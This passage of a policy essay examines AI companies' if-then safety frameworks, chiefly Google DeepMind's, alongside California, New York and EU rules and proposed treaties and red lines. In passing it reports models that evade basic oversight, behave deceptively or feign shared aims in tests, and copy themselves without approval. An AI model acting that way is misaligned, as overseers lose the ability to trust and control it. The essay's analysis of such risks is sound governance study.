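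| Ability | Critical level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
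| Speeding up AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The April version added lower Tracked Capability Levels for weapons that could do significant but not severe harm, and for models able to evade basic oversight. Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That is sensible when a test has proved too easy, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by raising the threshold that triggered it.

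For misuse, Google will release a model that has reached a critical level only if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. That body may consider what other companies have released. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google's release probably adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. When OpenAI lowers its requirements because of a rival, it has to say so publicly, but Google's framework has no equivalent rule.

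Google also makes its most demanding safeguard depend on other companies. It recommends level 4 security for AI that can automate research, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it, because one company's security gives society little protection if attackers can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. Anthropic now also separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Two companies could sincerely want level 4 security and still go without it because each is waiting for the other.

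In the 2024 version, Google said that if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as refining its tests. Under the current version, Google can keep developing a model whose abilities could be dangerously misused as long as its security is adequate, and Google may count that security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. This commitment is narrower than the Seoul promise. Google could reply that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, so theft is the main danger before release. For risks from the model itself, Google also reviews high-risk internal uses.

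The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement, particularly for its tracked levels and stricter security standard, but criticizes the new governance section as thin. That section is a single paragraph and doesn't name the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable.

According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, quoted by ConductAtlas, the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but did not give attackers enough help to reach the critical level.

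In September 2026 Google went further by initially withholding Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the decision four weeks after OpenAI released Astra with its own restrictions. The restriction doesn't by itself show that Argon reached a critical level, because Google can limit a release for other reasons, and its framework treats a small release as less risky than a large one.

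Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. The two companies may have been in different positions, but outsiders can't tell how different, because Anthropic set its threshold at a doubling and Google defined its threshold with the word "substantially".

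### From company policy to law

Companies can make if-then commitments voluntarily, the law can require them to write commitments and keep them, or a government can write the commitments itself. In 2024 Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued for the second approach. It reasoned that companies under competitive pressure will ignore voluntary promises, but that nobody yet knew enough about dangerous abilities to write specific triggers into law. California and New York chose the second approach.

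| Rule | Must a company follow its framework? | May it rewrite the framework? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
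| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Yes, if it has signed the code | Yes, if it tells the EU's AI Office what changed and why | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the EU's AI Act |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could fill the largest gap in the other state laws, which is that officials depend on what companies and whistleblowers tell them. How much the audits help will depend on whether auditors can see the evidence that companies now redact.

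Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment. Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can now take it to court, both for the breach and for misleading the public about its compliance. But the law doesn't require a framework to contain a promise to pause, and it allows a company to remove one. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It had written a separate framework to comply with the law, so it isn't clear that SB 53 ever covered the promise.

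Vague wording also causes trouble in law, where a company can benefit from ambiguity in rules it wrote itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

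The American fines are also tiny for companies of this size. At Anthropic's September rate of about $65 billion a year, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue. If keeping a promise would cost a company $200 million in delayed sales, a $1 million fine would not change its decision even if the fine were certain. A fine of 3% of $65 billion, almost $2 billion, would outweigh that cost if the chance of having to pay were above about 10%. (The EU would use the previous year's turnover, which was lower.) Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter companies more than the state fines.

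The EU code also demands more than the state laws. A company that signs must decide beforehand what level of risk is acceptable, and may continue developing or selling a model only if the risk stays within that level. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce severe risks apply to Meta anyway. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI since August 2026. Companies propose their own risk levels, so whether the Commission rejects lenient ones will matter more than the code's wording.

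Legislators can loosen an if-then rule before it takes effect, just as companies can. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. The changes were public, though, and elected politicians had to agree to them.

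### A treaty with a trigger

A law in one country doesn't bind developers in another, so some campaigners want governments to make if-then commitments themselves. In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when AI had reached that point, because they know how to test models and don't belong to the companies.

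The treaty would not restrict existing AI or narrow systems such as climate models. Developers could still build more general AI if they showed a regulator that the annual risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% (one in 50,000), which the proposal gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors. Ten such systems running at that limit for twenty years would carry a combined risk of about 0.4%, if the risks were independent. Reactor engineers can estimate small risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records for advanced AI. A regulator might therefore never approve a system unless it accepted an estimate that nobody could verify.

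Like Karnofsky's formula, the treaty could attract governments that doubt AI will ever be so dangerous. But a government that signs for that reason has not really agreed to stop, and its doubts are likely to return when the trigger is near. One critic asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop when you get there". By then the leading country would have the most to gain from continuing, and each side would suspect the other of training in secret. The critic also asked how countries would verify one another's compliance. The proposal argued that they would have reason to, but didn't describe a method.

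This objection is serious, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge supports it. But the objection doesn't show that an unconditional halt would be easier to achieve. Governments that won't promise to stop later are unlikely to stop now, and a treaty signed early would at least give them time to build an inspection system before they needed it. The treaty's supporters could partly answer the objection by setting the trigger well before the danger point and requiring inspections from the first day.

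### Triggers from 2020

Another proposal would hold companies to "retroactive" if-then commitments, with triggers they would probably have accepted some years ago. In its example, a hypothetical commitment written in 2020 would require developers to pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things in tests, or come close, but the companies have not paused. Under the proposal, they should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place.

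The argument points to a real weakness in if-then rules. People tend to set a trigger at whatever would alarm them now, but by the time a model reaches it, they have grown used to models nearly as capable. Each adjustment to the trigger can look reasonable even when the adjustments add up to a large change. Anthropic made one such adjustment when it relaxed its rule for models that can copy themselves.

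But a trigger can also move because people have learned something. Someone in 2020 might have supposed that an AI able to deceive a tester would soon be too dangerous to use, but millions of people now use such systems every day. With hindsight, it is easy to choose only imaginary triggers that models have already passed. Nobody promised to act on these triggers, so a company that ignores them has not broken a promise. Waiting for researchers to agree could also turn a pause into a permanent ban, since they disagree about nearly everything else.

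Companies could guard against drift in their triggers by keeping every past version for comparison and reporting each year which versions their newest model would have met. Readers could then see how much the triggers had changed and judge the reasons.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement. Its suggestions included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human approval. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced the call at the United Nations in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations.

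With less than four weeks left, there is no sign of such an agreement. The UN has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither can impose binding rules. Governments had already made a more modest promise at Seoul, where 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's announcement. Two and a half years later, companies still use their own thresholds.

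The campaigners were right to name a date, because a treaty with no deadline is easy to put off. They never predicted a catastrophe in 2026, so if governments miss the deadline, that won't be evidence that the campaigners were wrong about the dangers of AI. It will be some evidence that governments wouldn't stop when a treaty's trigger is reached. The campaigners will then face the same choice as climate activists in 2030. If they set a new date without explaining why the old one mattered, the new one will be easier to ignore.
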